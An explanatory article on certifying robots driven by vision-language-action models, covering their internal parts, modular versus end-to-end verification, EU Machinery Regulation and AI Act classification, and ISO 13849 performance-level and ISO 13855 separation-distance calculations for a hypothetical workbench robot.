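# Safety certification of learned robot policies, part by part and end to end

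## What a learned robot policy is, and what certifying it means

A robot policy is the software that turns sensor readings into motion commands. For decades engineers wrote it by hand, as rules and equations. A learned policy is instead trained on data, usually recordings of people steering a robot through a task. The most general learned policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a plain-language instruction and output robot actions.

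In safety certification, an assessor examines a machine, or one part of it, against written requirements and attests that it meets them. The practice developed around older machines. In robotics, the parts certified this way are separate components, such as an emergency stop or a laser scanner that halts the arm when somebody steps too close. A vision-language-action model (VLA) handles images, language and motion inside one network, so a dangerous movement need not come from any single part. The certifier of such a robot has to decide how much to rely on evidence about the parts and how much on evidence about the whole, which requires knowing what the parts are.

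### One frame through OpenVLA

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions released OpenVLA in June 2024. It is no longer current, but it is still a useful example because its weights are public and its parts are easy to tell apart. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. The model takes a camera image and a typed instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot", as input.

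The vision encoder turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into numerical features using two networks side by side, DINOv2 and SigLIP. DINOv2's features hold low-level spatial detail, while SigLIP's relate more to what things are. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), each network outputs 256 lists of numbers, one for each small patch of the image. The encoder then joins the two lists for each patch into one.

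The connector, or projector, is a small network that converts each patch's list into the format in which the language model receives words. In OpenVLA that format is a list of 4,096 numbers, according to *ROCKET* (2026). For a single frame, the connector outputs 256 × 4,096 numbers, a little over a million, which is about seven times the 150,528 colour values in the image. None of these numbers has a unit or a name. Published descriptions differ on how many layers the connector has, with *OpenVLA* giving two and *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* giving three.

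The language backbone is a large language model, here Llama 2 with 32 layers. It processes the image patches and the words of the instruction as one sequence, and in each layer it can add information from the patches that show an eggplant to its representation of the word "eggplant".

OpenVLA outputs movements as text tokens. Each action has seven dimensions: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The developers divided each dimension into 256 bins and overwrote the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary with those bins. The model emits seven of these tokens, ordinary software converts them to numbers, and the arm moves a little. This cycle repeats about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. The action head, the part of a VLA that turns the backbone's output into motion commands, is in this case little more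 than the language model's normal output layer. The bins span the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training actions. The developers chose this range to keep outliers from making the bins coarser, not for safety, but it also limits the largest step the model can command.

For an assessor, how the developers trained the model matters more than its size. They trained OpenVLA on robot data with a single objective, matching the action tokens in the demonstrations, and used it to update the backbone, connector and encoder. Developers of vision-language models often leave the encoder unchanged at this stage, but OpenVLA's developers found that adjusting it was crucial for good control. OpenVLA's encoder therefore differs from the released versions of DINOv2 and SigLIP, and test results for those versions do not carry over to it. The makers of DINOv2, SigLIP and Llama 2 also have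 not published details of their training data.

### How current policies differ

Newer policies generate motion by a method called flow matching, which produces continuous values instead of bins. One example is π0.7, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. It has about 5 billion parameters, 860 million of them in a separate action head. The action head starts from random numbers and, in five steps, turns them into a chunk of 50 consecutive actions (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Because the starting numbers are random, the same picture and instruction can lead to different movements on different occasions. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that starts instead from the actions the robot has just executed, so an assessor has to ask what each design starts from.

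The robot executes 15 or 25 actions from each chunk before switching to a new one. At 50 actions a second, 25 actions take half a second. Computing a chunk also takes time, and π0.7 was trained to handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds. With the longest delay, the newest image used to choose an action can be about three quarters of a second old when the robot executes it.

π0.7 also takes in far more than one picture and one sentence. Up to four cameras contribute up to six past frames each. A further learned policy can break the task into subtasks such as "open the fridge door", and a separate image generator can supply pictures of how the scene ought to look a few seconds later. The prompt even has a field for mistakes, because the training data included failed attempts with labels, and at run time the developers always set that field to "false". Labels of this sort improved performance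 in the experiments of Ai and colleagues, but the setting guarantees nothing, and an assessor should not mistake it for a safeguard.

Even the list of parts varies between designs. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) present NEO-VLA, a policy without a separate vision encoder. A thin layer turns each region of 32 by 32 pixels directly into an input for the backbone, and the action head reads from many of the backbone's 40 layers. Swapping the internal signals of early layers between observations caused substantially larger errors in the predicted actions than disturbing later layers did. Much of the information that steers the arm is therefore available early in the backbone. A test procedure for the output of a vision encoder could not be applied to this policy.

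Whereas NEO-VLA removes a part, Google DeepMind has added a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, above its VLA. The reasoning model plans the task, coordinates with the VLA to carry out the steps and tracks progress (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The network can also run off the robot. Physical Intelligence has offered cloud-hosted inference for its latest models since October 2026.

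### Robots with separate modules

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional alternative as a stack of perception, planning and control. A perception module takes the camera image and outputs a list of objects, with entries such as "person, 2.1 metres ahead, standing still". A planner turns the list into a path, and a controller drives the motors to follow it. Each interface carries quantities with units, so an engineer can write a requirement for each module and test it alone.

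Suppose, for example, that the perception module must list every person within 4 metres and locate each one to within 10 centimetres. The planner must keep its path at least 50 centimetres from every listed person, and the controller must keep the robot within 5 centimetres of that path. If all three requirements hold, the robot stays at least 50 − 10 − 5 = 35 centimetres from anybody who stands still. We can derive this figure without testing the whole robot, but someone must still check that the requirements leave no gaps between them. For instance, this argument doesn't cover a person who is walking.

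A robot is modular because it has interfaces between its parts, and it matters little whether those parts are learned. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists robots that use a large pretrained model only for perception, or only to choose from a library of ready-made skills. These robots contain a neural network but still have interfaces where an engineer can state a requirement.

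Interfaces lose information. A list of objects contains only what its designer included, so if it has no entry for which way a knife points, the planner cannot take that into account. Fan and colleagues think that a fixed vision encoder in a VLA similarly discards the fine geometry that manipulation depends on. Li and colleagues credit VLAs with handling new objects and new instructions in ways that specialised systems could not for decades. Developers give up the interfaces to gain capability, so a certifier who simply asks for them back is asking for a less capable robot.

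### The vocabulary of assurance

Verification checks that an item meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that an item built to those requirements suits its intended use. A scanner can pass verification because it detects a leg at 3 metres, and the robot can still fail validation because people at this workplace lean in above the height the scanner covers. Certification is a formal attestation, normally by an independent body, that a defined item meets defined requirements. For some products in the European Union, that body is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products before sale. The assessor often reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

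The central term in machine safety is the safety function. ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery, defines it as a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, gives a complete definition of one such function for a lathe with a safety door. Opening the front door in automatic mode must bring one particular axis to a controlled stop within 800 milliseconds, and the designers expect this to happen six times an hour on average. The definition specifies a trigger, a reaction, a dangerous part, an operating mode and a time limit. It also includes a required performance level, a reliability rating from a to e, which is c for this door. In the hardware, a position switch detects the open door, a safety relay interprets the signal, and a frequency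 converter stops the axis while an encoder on the motor monitors the movement.

Safe behaviour by a learned model is not the same as a safety function. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that detect people entering the robot's working area and are meant to stop the robot, as a laser scanner does in a conventional installation. The same page warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". To be safety-rated, it would need a definition as complete as the one for the lathe door, and evidence that the model meets it. Being software does not rule it out, since the European Union's Machinery Regulation expressly includes software among safety components.

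Two ways of gathering such evidence are common. Modular verification means checking each part against its own requirement and then reasoning from the parts to the whole robot, as in the sum that ended at 35 centimetres. End-to-end verification means checking how the whole robot behaves in response to its raw inputs, for example by placing people in its way and measuring how close it comes to them. Neither method is limited to one architecture. Engineers routinely test modular robots end to end, and a researcher can try to verify a VLA part by part.

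### A robot at a workbench

A wheeled robot with one arm, for example, might fetch parts and tools from a store and bring them to a bench where people assemble equipment. A VLA controls the wheels and arm using camera images and instructions such as "bring me the utility knife". If the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, and the VLA has the timing of π0.7 at its slowest setting on a robot with 50 actions a second, the robot can be acting on a picture three quarters of a second old. It can therefore roll about 75 centimetres using a picture taken before a person stepped out.

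The robot can hit a person, and it can hand someone a knife blade first. Distance, speed and force fully describe the collision. The blade is a semantic hazard, a danger that depends on what objects or instructions mean. The same arm movement at the same speed would be harmless if the gripper held a spanner or the knife were turned round. Developers' own evaluations may not cover this robot at all. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card of a VLA that runs on the robot itself, reports evaluation mainly on standing two-armed robots and excludes the risks of mobile platforms from its scope. The card recommends adding a reasoning model for semantic safety, low-level controllers for collision-free motion, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

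Harm at the bench can happen in three ways. The first is a random hardware fault, a breakdown at an unpredictable moment. For example, the contacts of a relay weld together, and the wheels keep their power after a stop command. The second is a design error, a mistake by the people who built the robot that every copy repeats under the same conditions. For example, VLAs commonly output scaled numbers that software converts into physical units for the particular robot. If an integrator loads a larger robot's conversion table, every step is too long. In the third, nothing has broken and the software runs as its developers built it, but it is not good enough for the situation. For example, the robot drives on when someone kneels behind a crate, because the training data held few kneeling people. Car engineers have a separate standard for this kind of harm, ISO 21448.

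Each cause needs different evidence. Failure statistics for relays help with the welded contacts, and a review against the specification should catch the wrong table, but neither helps with the kneeling person. With a learned policy, it can also be hard to tell a design error from an insufficiency. If the developers collected no examples of people kneeling, one assessor may call that a mistake and another a limit of the method, and only a written requirement about kneeling people could settle the disagreement.

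### Parts without requirements

A certificate needs an item with a boundary and a stated requirement for that item. The lathe door has both. OpenVLA's connector outputs 4,096 numbers for each of 256 patches, but no one can write the requirement for them because no one knows what they should be. Training rewarded only correct actions at the policy's output, so any other numbers that led to those actions would have served as well.

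One could instead require that a simple classifier be able to tell from the encoder's output whether a person is in view. An engineer can test this, and a policy that fails has a serious problem. Passing proves much less, since the later layers may not use that information. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) also argue in *VLA-Forget* that unwanted behaviour can be spread across the encoder, connector and backbone, in which case no requirement on just one of them would catch it.

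Certifying the policy as a whole solves the problem of the missing requirement, because anybody can understand a requirement such as "Never offer a person the blade." But the lathe door is either open or shut, whereas the policy's input can be any camera image combined with any sentence a person might say, so tests can cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

Kim and colleagues would instead put the boundary around separate safety mechanisms that monitor the policy and can overrule it. This is familiar engineering for the collision, because a scanner and a brake can be given a requirement as exact as the lathe's. The knife is harder because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a filter that enforces physical limits cannot detect that a handover is dangerous, and a device that could recognise the blade would very probably be another learned model.

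## Finding out which rules apply and who must assess the robot

Two kinds of rules, laws and standards, apply to a robot like the one at the workbench. Laws are compulsory and state in general terms what a machine must achieve. Expert committees write standards, which contain the technical detail and are usually voluntary. To find out which rules are relevant, the certifier establishes four facts in order: what the robot is for, how it moves, whether a learned component performs a safety function, and where the maker will sell it.

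The robot's use comes first because the same hardware can fall under different rules depending on its job. A robot that fetches tools in a factory is an industrial robot, and its main standard is ISO 10218. If it carries trays in a hotel, it is a service robot and the standard is ISO 13482. If its maker intends it to treat patients, it is a medical device, which has its own legislation. The same holds for humanoids, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a guide for the French trade publication Robot Magazine. A buyer therefore has to define the robot's work before talking to a manufacturer.

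The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, excludes machines built specially for research and temporary laboratory use, as well as many electrical household appliances. A VLA robot may therefore have run in a university for years without anyone having to assess it as a product.

### The robot and its application

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 is for the maker of the robot, which here means the arm and its controller. Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that combines the arm with a gripper, tools, fences and other machines to do a particular job. The US version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts, so duties are divided the same way in an American factory.

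The maker must build in the safety functions that an integrator will need, including an emergency stop, a protective stop and monitored limits on speed and position. The maker must also declare how reliable each function is, normally as a performance level, and supply data such as the arm's stopping distance. The 2011 edition mostly set one reliability requirement for all these functions, while the 2025 edition sets requirements function by function. The 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, with less strict requirements for the small, slow ones.

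The integrator must assess the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece, the layout and the people nearby, then choose safeguards and check that they work. An arm that stops when it touches somebody's hand may be harmless with an empty gripper but dangerous when holding a knife. The arm's manufacturer cannot know what it will hold. For this reason, the 2025 edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Part 2 now includes the guidance on contact force and pressure that used to be in ISO/TS 15066.

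European law divides the work in a similar way. Under the Machinery Regulation, an arm that cannot perform a specific application by itself is "partly completed machinery", and its maker issues only a declaration of incorporation. Whoever turns it into a working machine becomes the manufacturer, signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. A factory that builds a robot cell for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. However, a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application already counts as machinery, so a robot maker cannot avoid these duties by leaving the customer to download the policy.

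A VLA makes the integrator's task harder because it accepts any sentence as an instruction and so has no fixed application. Someone has to write down which objects the robot may handle, where it may go and which instructions it will accept. For the robot at the bench, that includes deciding whether the store should contain knives.

### Wheels, legs and missing standards

How a robot moves determines which further standards apply. The bench robot has an arm and wheels, so the standards in the first two rows of this table apply to it.

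| Robot | Main standards | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm, fixed or on a mobile base | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2; ANSI/A3 R15.06 in the US | New editions published in 2025 |
| Wheeled industrial robot | ISO 3691-4; ANSI/A3 R15.08 in the US | Published |
| Service robot | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition published; new edition in final approval in September 2026 |
| Industrial robot that balances actively | ISO 25785-1 | In preparation; no publication date as of September 2026 |

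Balancing robots need their own standard because an ordinary emergency stop can make them dangerous. It cuts the power to the motors, so an arm bolted to the floor stands still, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. ISO 25785-1 is the text most likely to cover a humanoid walking through a factory. The guide that Le Fil Robotique summarised checked five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots, and none had been published.

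A company may still sell a humanoid in Europe without such a standard, but it has to show directly that the robot meets the law's general requirements, and the assessor has no agreed figures to compare it with. Academic research offers limited help. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with less attention to standards.

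Even the general standard on risk assessment is in dispute. A draft revision of ISO 12100 would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. In April 2026 France told the EU's machinery experts that this appears incompatible with the Machinery Regulation, which France reads as requiring physical barriers. According to the draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (European Commission, 2026), some participants replied that physical guards should not be the only solution. The outcome matters for the bench robot because it cannot hand tools to someone on the other side of a physical barrier.

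### Self-declaration and notified bodies

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements, which a manufacturer can meet in any suitable way. If a product is built to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal.

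Annex I determines who assesses the machine. If a machine is in none of its categories, the manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles the technical documentation and signs the declaration without an outside examiner. Annex I has no category for robots as such, so this is the normal route for both industrial arms and humanoids.

Part B of Annex I contains products such as band saws and presses. It also includes protective devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions, both of which robots depend on. Makers of Part B products may self-declare only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise they need a notified body. That condition is hard to meet for a person detector based on machine learning. The European Commission has nearly finished reviewing about 670 existing standards for use under the new law, and will cite them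 with restrictions where needed. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report by the construction equipment makers' association, lists AI-based safety functions among the subjects of that review.

Part A always requires a notified body, but the manufacturer can choose one of three procedures. In a type examination, the body examines a representative design, and the manufacturer then declares that each unit matches it. Under full quality assurance, the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. In unit verification, the body examines each machine.

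To check whether an outside body, called a notified body, took part, a buyer can look for its identification number after the CE marking. For a machine with a built-in learning system, the notified body assesses only that system, as the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm. The manufacturer alone vouches for the rest of the robot.

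Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but they do not cover new requirements. According to the European Commission, a product that needs a type examination for the new AI or cybersecurity requirements can get a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

Two of the six categories in Part A cover systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Category 5 is for safety components sold separately, and category 6 is for machines with such a system built in. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) points out that most machine-learning systems run with fixed parameters once deployed. Whether a notified body has to be involved for a frozen network of this kind depends on how "self-evolving"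 is interpreted.

On the narrow reading, a system evolves only if it keeps learning after it is sold. Several passages in the law support this reading. Recital 12 of the Machinery Regulation describes machinery that "can learn to perform new actions", and Annex III requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour during the product's life. A frozen network does not evolve in this way. Given the same inputs and the same random starting numbers, it should produce the same movement in its fifth year as on its first day. VLAs are harder to classify, since one with frozen weights may still carry out an instruction that nobody has given it before.

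The broad reading also covers networks that finished learning before the sale. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* applies the test to the system's capability, so a pre-trained model that behaves adaptively in operation may qualify. Intertek sells certification and would gain from this reading, but a concern behind the law also supports it. When the European Commission proposed the law, one of its concerns was whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before a product goes on sale (*Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202*, 2021). That problem also exists for frozen networks, as in the example of the person kneeling behind a crate.

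The narrow reading would also leave the two categories almost empty. Annex III already prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. Under that restriction, few manufacturers would use a system that keeps learning for a safety function.

Official guidance has not settled the matter. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions among the experts drafting the Commission's guide to the law. On 5 November 2026 the Machinery Expert Group approved four chapters, on subjects such as seat belts and vibration. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the drafters had not agreed on the AI chapter. The finished guide will not be binding. IBF Solutions also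 reports that four industry associations have asked for a later start for categories 5 and 6.

The table shows where the disagreement makes a difference, for a robot that is in Annex I for no other reason.

| Frozen learned network | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the robot but performs no safety function | Self-declaration | Self-declaration |
| Built into the robot and performs a safety function | Self-declaration | Notified body |
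| Sold separately as a person detector | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every requirement | Notified body |

The wording favours the narrow reading, but a manufacturer who self-declares when the law required a notified body has put a non-compliant robot on the market, and authorities can order its withdrawal. Going to a notified body unnecessarily loses only money and time. Until a court or the Commission clarifies the term, a manufacturer whose frozen network performs a safety function has good reason to ask a notified body first and keep the answer on file.

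### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Machinery with AI in it was also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act has its own Annex I, which lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly, on top of the product law. For products under Section B, hardly any of those requirements apply directly, and the product law has to contain equivalent ones.

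*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication. The Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and robustness, as well as its duties on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own harmonised AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

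The change was contentious. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that it came at short notice. Supporters wanted to remove overlapping duties, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the result ensures an equivalent level of health and safety. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards, and workers can die if it fails.

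The move does not by itself make machinery wait longer for high-risk AI rules. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then even under Section A. Whether the move weakens protection depends on what the Commission writes. For about eighteen months from January 2027, certifiers have to work with Annex III as it stands.

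The uncertainty over frozen networks also affects these future requirements. The AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product law requires third-party assessment. Under the Omnibus, "safety component" here includes any component whose malfunction endangers people. A VLA that drives a heavy arm could fit that description without performing a safety function. But if the Machinery Regulation does not require assessment by a notified body, the new AI requirements do not apply.

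The Omnibus has also made some of the notified bodies' guidance out of date. In one of its sheets, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery tells notified bodies to check learning systems directly against the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The experts endorsed that sheet in November 2025, when machinery was still in Section A. A manufacturer should therefore ask a notified body which requirements it intends to use.

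### The United States and China

No US federal agency approves an industrial robot before it goes on sale. Employers must by law keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and they can cite R15.06 as a measure of good practice. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, has asked policymakers to keep to voluntary, industry-led standards. Her company has a commercial interest in that outcome.

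China's national standards, the GB 11291 series, follow earlier editions of ISO 10218. China also has a voluntary certification mark for robots, called CR. A manufacturer can reuse much of the same engineering evidence in all three markets, but neither a CR certificate nor an R15.06 compliance report replaces the European declaration.

### Classifying the workbench robot

Suppose a company builds the bench robot, trains the VLA itself and sells the robot in the EU in March 2027. In the first version, the VLA is outside every safety function. A bought-in laser scanner detects people, and a separate safety controller stops the wheels and arm. In its risk assessment, the company does not count anything the VLA has learned about avoiding people as protection. The scanner and the controller are Part B products, so their makers have dealt with whether a notified body must assess them. The robot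 itself is not in Annex I, so the company can self-declare.

The knife also needs a solution that does not depend on the VLA. The Machinery Regulation sets an order of priority: first remove the hazard, then add protective measures, and only then warn people about what remains. The company could stock only knives with blades that stay locked inside the handle until a person releases them. If such a knife is available, a label saying "take care when accepting tools" would not be enough.

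Under the broad reading, this version would still face additional requirements, because some of Annex III's rules for self-evolving control systems are not limited to safety functions. The control system must not make the robot act beyond "its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible at all times to correct the robot. A list of permitted tasks, tools and areas would then be legally required, even though no notified body would check it.

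In the second version, the company stocks ordinary knives and relies on the VLA to hand them over handle first. That behaviour now reduces a risk, and its failure would increase that risk, so it fits the Regulation's definition of a safety function even if the brochure calls it a convenience feature. An assessor can check this by removing the behaviour from the risk assessment. If the remaining risk is no longer acceptable, the VLA is part of a safety function.

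Because the company does not sell the VLA separately, category 6 is the relevant one. Under the narrow reading, the company may still self-declare, but it must be able to show that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. Under the broad reading, it needs a notified body, and by August 2028 the new AI requirements would also apply.

A VLA bought from an outside supplier would be harder to classify. Category 6 covers only systems that nobody has sold independently. Category 5 requires a safety component, which under the Machinery Regulation must be something the robot can work without or that an ordinary component could replace. The supplier could argue that the VLA is not a safety component because the robot cannot move without it. A notified body could reply that another VLA, without the training on handles, would also make the robot move.

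In either category, the notified body would also have to decide what to examine. If a robot has a separate neural network for detecting people, the notified body can assess that network and leave the rest to the manufacturer. The bench robot uses the same weights to turn the knife, steer the wheels and interpret the instruction, so the whole policy performs the safety function.

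## Rating safety subsystems, and why a neural network does not fit the method

The manufacturer or notified body assessing a safety function has to establish how reliable it must be and how reliable it is. Machine builders usually do both with ISO 13849-1, which defines performance levels (PL) a to e and was last revised in 2023. The method suits the protective stop in the first version of the bench robot, where a scanner, a safety controller and the drives stop the machine without relying on the VLA.

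### The level the stop needs

The assessor imagines the robot without the stop and judges how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid harm. The required level starts at PL a. It rises by two steps if the injury could be serious and normally irreversible, by one if exposure is frequent or long, and by one more if people have little chance of avoiding harm.

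The bench robot is heavy enough to crush a hand against the bench, and people work beside it all day. Together these make three steps, so the required level is PL d. At 1 metre per second, most people can see the robot coming and step aside, but if the bench stood in a corner with no way out, the stop would need PL e. The VLA can also affect this judgement, because people avoid a machine more easily when they can predict its path, and a policy that starts from random numbers may pass on the left one day and on the right the next. Where a product standard such as ISO 10218 prescribes a level for a function, that level takes precedence over the assessor's estimate.

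### How components earn a rating

Each level corresponds to a range of PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead, and IEC 62061 applies them to machinery. The two scales match as follows.

| Performance level | PFHD (per hour) | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | None |
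| b | 3×10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3×10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Four hardware properties determine the PFHD. One is the channel structure. A channel is a complete path from detecting the danger to stopping the machine, and a function may have one channel, one channel with automatic tests, or two channels that can each stop the machine alone.

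Another is the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel, or MTTFD. For parts that wear out by switching, engineers calculate it from B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of a batch have failed dangerously. The MTTFD in years is B10D divided by one tenth of the operations per year. A relay with a B10D of 400,000 that switches six times an hour for 4,000 hours a year performs 24,000 operations a year, so its MTTFD is 400,000 ÷ 2,400, or about 167 years. For most structures, the standard caps MTTFD at 100 years per channel. A single untested channel at that cap has a dangerous failure rate of 1 ÷ (100 × 8,760 hours), or 1.14×10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only PL c, so PL d requires automatic tests or a second channel.

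Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the automatic tests detect. If a relay's contacts weld together, for example, the controller can detect that they did not open and prevent the robot from restarting. The standard rates coverage as low from 60% to below 90%, medium from 90% to below 99%, and high at 99% or above.

The last property is resistance to common-cause failures, in which one event disables both channels. Designers score points for measures such as separate cabling, different technologies and protection against interference, and they need at least 65 out of 100. The standard's simplified method then assumes that about 2% of a channel's dangerous failures also affect the other. If each channel has a dangerous failure rate of 1.14×10⁻⁶ per hour, common causes contribute 2.3×10⁻⁸ per hour, which is small enough for the total to still meet PL e. If the two channels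 always failed together, the rate would be 1.14×10⁻⁶ per hour, the same as for a single channel.

### Adding up the protective stop

Makers of safety components do this work for their own products and publish the result, so the integrator only has to add the figures. The values here are illustrative and do not come from any real data sheet.

| Subsystem | PFHD (per hour) |
|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 1.0×10⁻⁷ |
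| Safety controller | 1×10⁻⁸ |
| Drive stop | 5×10⁻⁹ |
| Whole protective stop | 1.15×10⁻⁷ |

The total is within the PL d band, and the scanner accounts for 87% of it. In a fleet of 1,000 robots running around the clock, about one protective stop a year would fail dangerously. That failure would injure someone only if a person were in the way before anyone noticed the fault. The bench in the corner needs PL e, which this stop does not meet. A better controller would not help, because the scanner alone already reaches the limit of 10⁻⁷.

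Under ISO 13849-1, a chain of subsystems cannot have a higher performance level (PL) than its lowest-rated subsystem, because each level also includes non-numerical requirements, such as those for software. A scanner certified only for PL c would limit the stop to PL c, even if the summed failure rate met the limit for a higher level.

Addition works here because the stop fails dangerously only if at least one of the three subsystems does. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, even when the events are related, so the subsystems do not have to fail independently. Each subsystem must still have a defined output and a defined dangerous failure at its interface. The scanner's output is a signal that is either on or off, and its dangerous failure is to leave the signal on while somebody is in the zone. Its maker can count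 such failures without knowing which robot the scanner will be used on.

To show that two redundant channels will rarely fail at once, however, an engineer multiplies their failure probabilities, which requires the failures to be independent. The standard therefore has a separate score for common causes of failure.

### How far away the scanner must detect people

A reliable stop also has to come in time. ISO 13855 covers the placing of safeguards, and its third edition appeared in November 2024. Drives and Controls' *safety standard en iso 13855* gives the current formula for the minimum separation distance:

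S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

K is the approach speed, and T is the response time of the whole system, from detection to standstill. DDS allows for how far a person can reach past the point of detection. Z covers supplements such as scanner measurement error and brake wear, according to Controls, Drives & Automation. The calculation must also include any movement of the danger point towards the person after the scanner triggers, which matters for a robot on wheels.

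For the bench robot, assume the following:

- K is 2.6 metres per second: 1.6 for a walking person, which is the standard's customary value, plus 1.0 for the robot.
- T is 0.40 seconds: 0.08 for the scanner, 0.02 for the controller and 0.30 for braking.
- DDS is 1.2 metres, the most that the 2010 edition's formula gave for somebody walking into a horizontal scanning field. The new edition has flat-rate values for this case, which a real calculation must use.
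- Z is 0.1 metres.

The result is 2.6 × 0.40 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.34 metres. This is slightly cautious because it assumes the robot moves at full speed until braking ends. The response times can be added for much the same reason as the failure rates. Each subsystem passes a finished signal to the next, and its maker guarantees a maximum response time.

If the VLA detected people, its newest image could be 0.75 seconds old when the robot acted on it. T would rise to at least 1.05 seconds and the distance to about 4 metres. Even these figures assume that the model reacts to the first image with a person in it, and nobody can guarantee that the way a scanner's maker guarantees a response time of 0.08 seconds.

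The distance can vary. In *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026), Amir Sharif, founder of the robot safety company 3Laws, argues that safety zones should grow and shrink as robots and people move, and that existing practice relies on static worst cases. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 partly allows for this. SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Slovenian edition of the standard, lists a calculation of dynamic separation distance for mobile machines among the main changes. A robot that slows down near the bench can then work with a smaller zone without using a neural network.

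### Where a network breaks the method

Suppose the company replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network that detects people. The computer running the network can break down at random like any other, and an engineer can estimate how often. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an unchanged national edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the main international document on AI in safety functions. It cites research that found deep networks fairly insensitive to soft errors, momentary faults such as a flipped bit in memory. The hardware of an AI camera can therefore have a valid and acceptably low PFHD.

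That figure does not include cases where the network misses a person while all the hardware is working. A buyer who sees "PL d" on such a camera should ask which failures the rating covers.

A neural network's failure to detect a person is a systematic failure, which IEC 61508 defines as one with a deterministic cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. Sharif objects to neural models in safety systems because they are not inherently deterministic, but even a fully deterministic network can miss a person kneeling behind a crate every time.

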